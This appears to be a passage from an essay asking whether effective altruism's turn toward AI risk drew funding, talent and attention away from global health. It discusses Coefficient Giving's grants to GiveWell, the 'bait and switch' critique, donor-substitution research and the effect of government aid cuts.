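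In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved its cost-effectiveness threshold to about 1,000, so it would pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life. By its conversion, that is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's threshold was 6 times the benchmark, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good with the same money. Berger also values GiveWell's grants as a small form of worldview diversification, because they are safer than Coefficient's bets on research and policy. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of thresholds already accounts for this.

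Coefficient had two reasons related to AI for spending more on health. The main one was that it expected new money, presumably much of it from shares in AI companies. The other was that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor people would need less help later. A fixed health budget would therefore do more good if Coefficient spent it soon. This second reason affects the timing of health spending, not the total. Some members of the movement objected to the increase because they thought the money would achieve more over ten years in causes such as AI and biosecurity.

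In 2021 Coefficient planned to give GiveWell $500 million a year, but only for 2022 and 2023. Had that rate continued, GiveWell would have received $2 billion by the end of 2025. It was allocated $650 million. The $1 billion for 2026 brings the total to $1.65 billion, compared with $2.5 billion at the planned rate. In November 2026 Reid announced another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2027 and 2028. If all of it arrives, the total by the end of 2028 will be $5.15 billion, compared with $3.5 billion at the old rate, but the extra money will come too late for children who died of malaria in the years when funding was lower.

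### The forum analysis of 2025

Much of the belief that AI was taking money from global health came from totals compiled by outsiders. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* concluded that the movement's grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that the "squeeze" on global health to pay for AI and similar priorities was taking effect in 2025. Its 2025 figures were projections from partial records, and the GiveWell projection was far too low.

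Readers supplied better numbers, and the author withdrew some of the conclusions. With more funders included, total giving no longer appeared to be falling. GiveWell's grants were holding steady but not growing as fast as the total. One commenter pointed out that funding for global health had fallen by 9% between 2022 and 2024, less than the 13% fall for long-term causes or the 23% fall for animal welfare. Another replied that global health had lost the most in dollars.

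After the revision, the data are consistent with a growing budget in which most of the growth goes to AI. Whether global health lost money depends on where that growth would otherwise have gone, which grant databases don't record. Another commenter reported that Coefficient's public records might be missing as much as half of its 2025 grants on catastrophic risks, so the early version probably understated AI's share as well as GiveWell's spending.

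### People and attention

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It thought such systems might arrive by 2030. It kept its older advice on other causes online but planned to produce little new material on them. This made the movement's best-known careers service less useful to students hoping to work on malaria.

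The change at 80,000 Hours was smaller than it sounds, because the organisation had ranked AI among the most pressing problems for years. Students can also get advice on global health careers elsewhere, for example from Probably Good, which is newer and covers a wider range of causes. GiveWell (2025) reports that its research team more than doubled in four years and that its number of senior researchers nearly tripled. This suggests that GiveWell can still hire despite competition from AI, but the figures don't measure how many good applicants it lost.

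Public attention is easier to study than funding. Critics often argue that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms throughout.

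That is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But the experiments measured concern, and people can worry about two causes at once even though they can't give the same money to both. The experiments also compared two kinds of harm from AI, and nobody seems to have run the same test comparing AI risk with malaria.

### The "bait and switch" charge

Some critics think the movement uses global poverty to recruit people and then steers them to AI. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, makes this argument, drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman. Gleiberman distinguishes a "public-facing" movement that talks about the global poor from a "core" that cares most about existential risk. On this account, poverty was a recruiting device from the start, so AI never displaced it.

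Most of the evidence comes from old forum posts. In 2011 an influential member of Giving What We Can advised that a new careers project should talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, if you take the arguments about existential risk seriously, work on it dwarfs poverty relief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on AI risk, called it "the actual plot" in 2013. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising group in the movement, said in 2018 that the group prioritised the long-term future but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Techdirt counts Singer's TED talk, which made the guide dog comparison famous, among the outreach meant to bring people into the top of a "funnel".

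The most convincing evidence that some prominent members presented the movement differently from how they saw it comes from members who were uneasy about this. Ozy Brennan complained in 2017 that people who gave only to an AI research institute were writing introductions to the movement full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, compared the structure to "a conspiracy or a church", with easy ideas on the outside and different ones further in. Sam Hilton described feeling that an 80,000 Hours adviser had a hidden agenda to push AI work.

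They don't support Techdirt's claim that the founders planned the deception from the first day. Yudkowsky spoke for himself and had his own AI institute to promote. MacAskill was describing a change in many people's views, and he said in the same message that saving a life in a poor country was still a good thing to do. The emphasis on AI wasn't well hidden either. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews, who now works at Coefficient, reported in Vox that people at a movement conference had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with AI risk. By 2019 a guide for members warned them about the bait-and-switch problem and advised them to mention a range of causes from the outset.

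The spending is also hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty is only a front. Coefficient Giving recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, and $350 million of its allocations that year went to GiveWell's recommendations, according to its *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

The charge is stronger for careers than for donations. Someone who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation pays for nets, whatever the person who recommended it thinks about AI. A student who came for advice on fighting poverty and left with a plan to work on AI has more reason to feel misled. But global health loses a worker only if the student would have worked on it without the movement, and many recruits would probably not have worked on either cause.

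### Whether guide dog schools lose donors

A donor who hears the guide dog comparison and gives to bednets instead of a guide dog school takes money from that school. AI grants have almost certainly taken no money from guide dog schools, since no funder was choosing between the two. The important question here is whether appeals for effective charities increase total giving or only redirect it.

*Lift and Shift* (2022), by the economists Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, examined a similar question using records of British donors' gifts to all charities before and after major disaster appeals. The appeals increased total giving. Donors changed the timing of some of their other gifts but didn't give less to other charities overall. If appeals for bednets work in the same way, guide dog schools would lose little in donations. Unlike disaster appeals, though, the guide dog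 comparison implies that donors' usual charity is a poor use of money.

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023), Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene let people split a gift between a favourite charity and a highly effective, expert-recommended one. Offering the split raised the money going to effective charities by 76%, and matching funds that grew with the effective charity's share raised it by a further 55%. When people split a sum they had already decided to give, the favourite charity loses whatever the effective one gains. A guide dog supporter who splits a planned $100 gift equally gives the guide dog school $50 less, though still $50 more than if they had switched entirely.

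The website that Caviola and Greene built on this idea raised just over $1.5 million in its first 14 months. Even if all of it would otherwise have gone to Guide Dogs, the charity would have lost less than 1% of its income over that time. But people often write their wills long before they die, so a change in donors' views could take years to affect its income from legacies.

### The effect of government aid cuts

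Since 2025, governments have cut spending on global health by far more than any shift in effective altruist funding could explain. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimated in July 2025 that international aid for health would fall from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025, a drop of 21%. The United States accounted for more than $9 billion of the drop, after the Trump administration dismantled the country's aid agency.

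That one-year fall of about $10.5 billion is 42 times the $250 million a year that GiveWell lost between 2022 and 2023. It also left the movement's health donors with more needs to meet. For example, on GiveWell's recommendation, Coefficient granted $3 million to Concern Worldwide for clinics in Somalia that had closed or reduced their services because of the cuts. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent more than 550 deaths, at roughly $5,500 each.

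If funders equalise marginal returns, the cuts ought to move money towards health, because good programmes that governments used to pay for now need a donor. Berger's letter lists the retreat of government aid among the reasons for giving more. Private donors can't fill the gap, though. Moving everything the movement spent on catastrophic risks in 2025 to global health would have replaced about 6% of that year's cuts.
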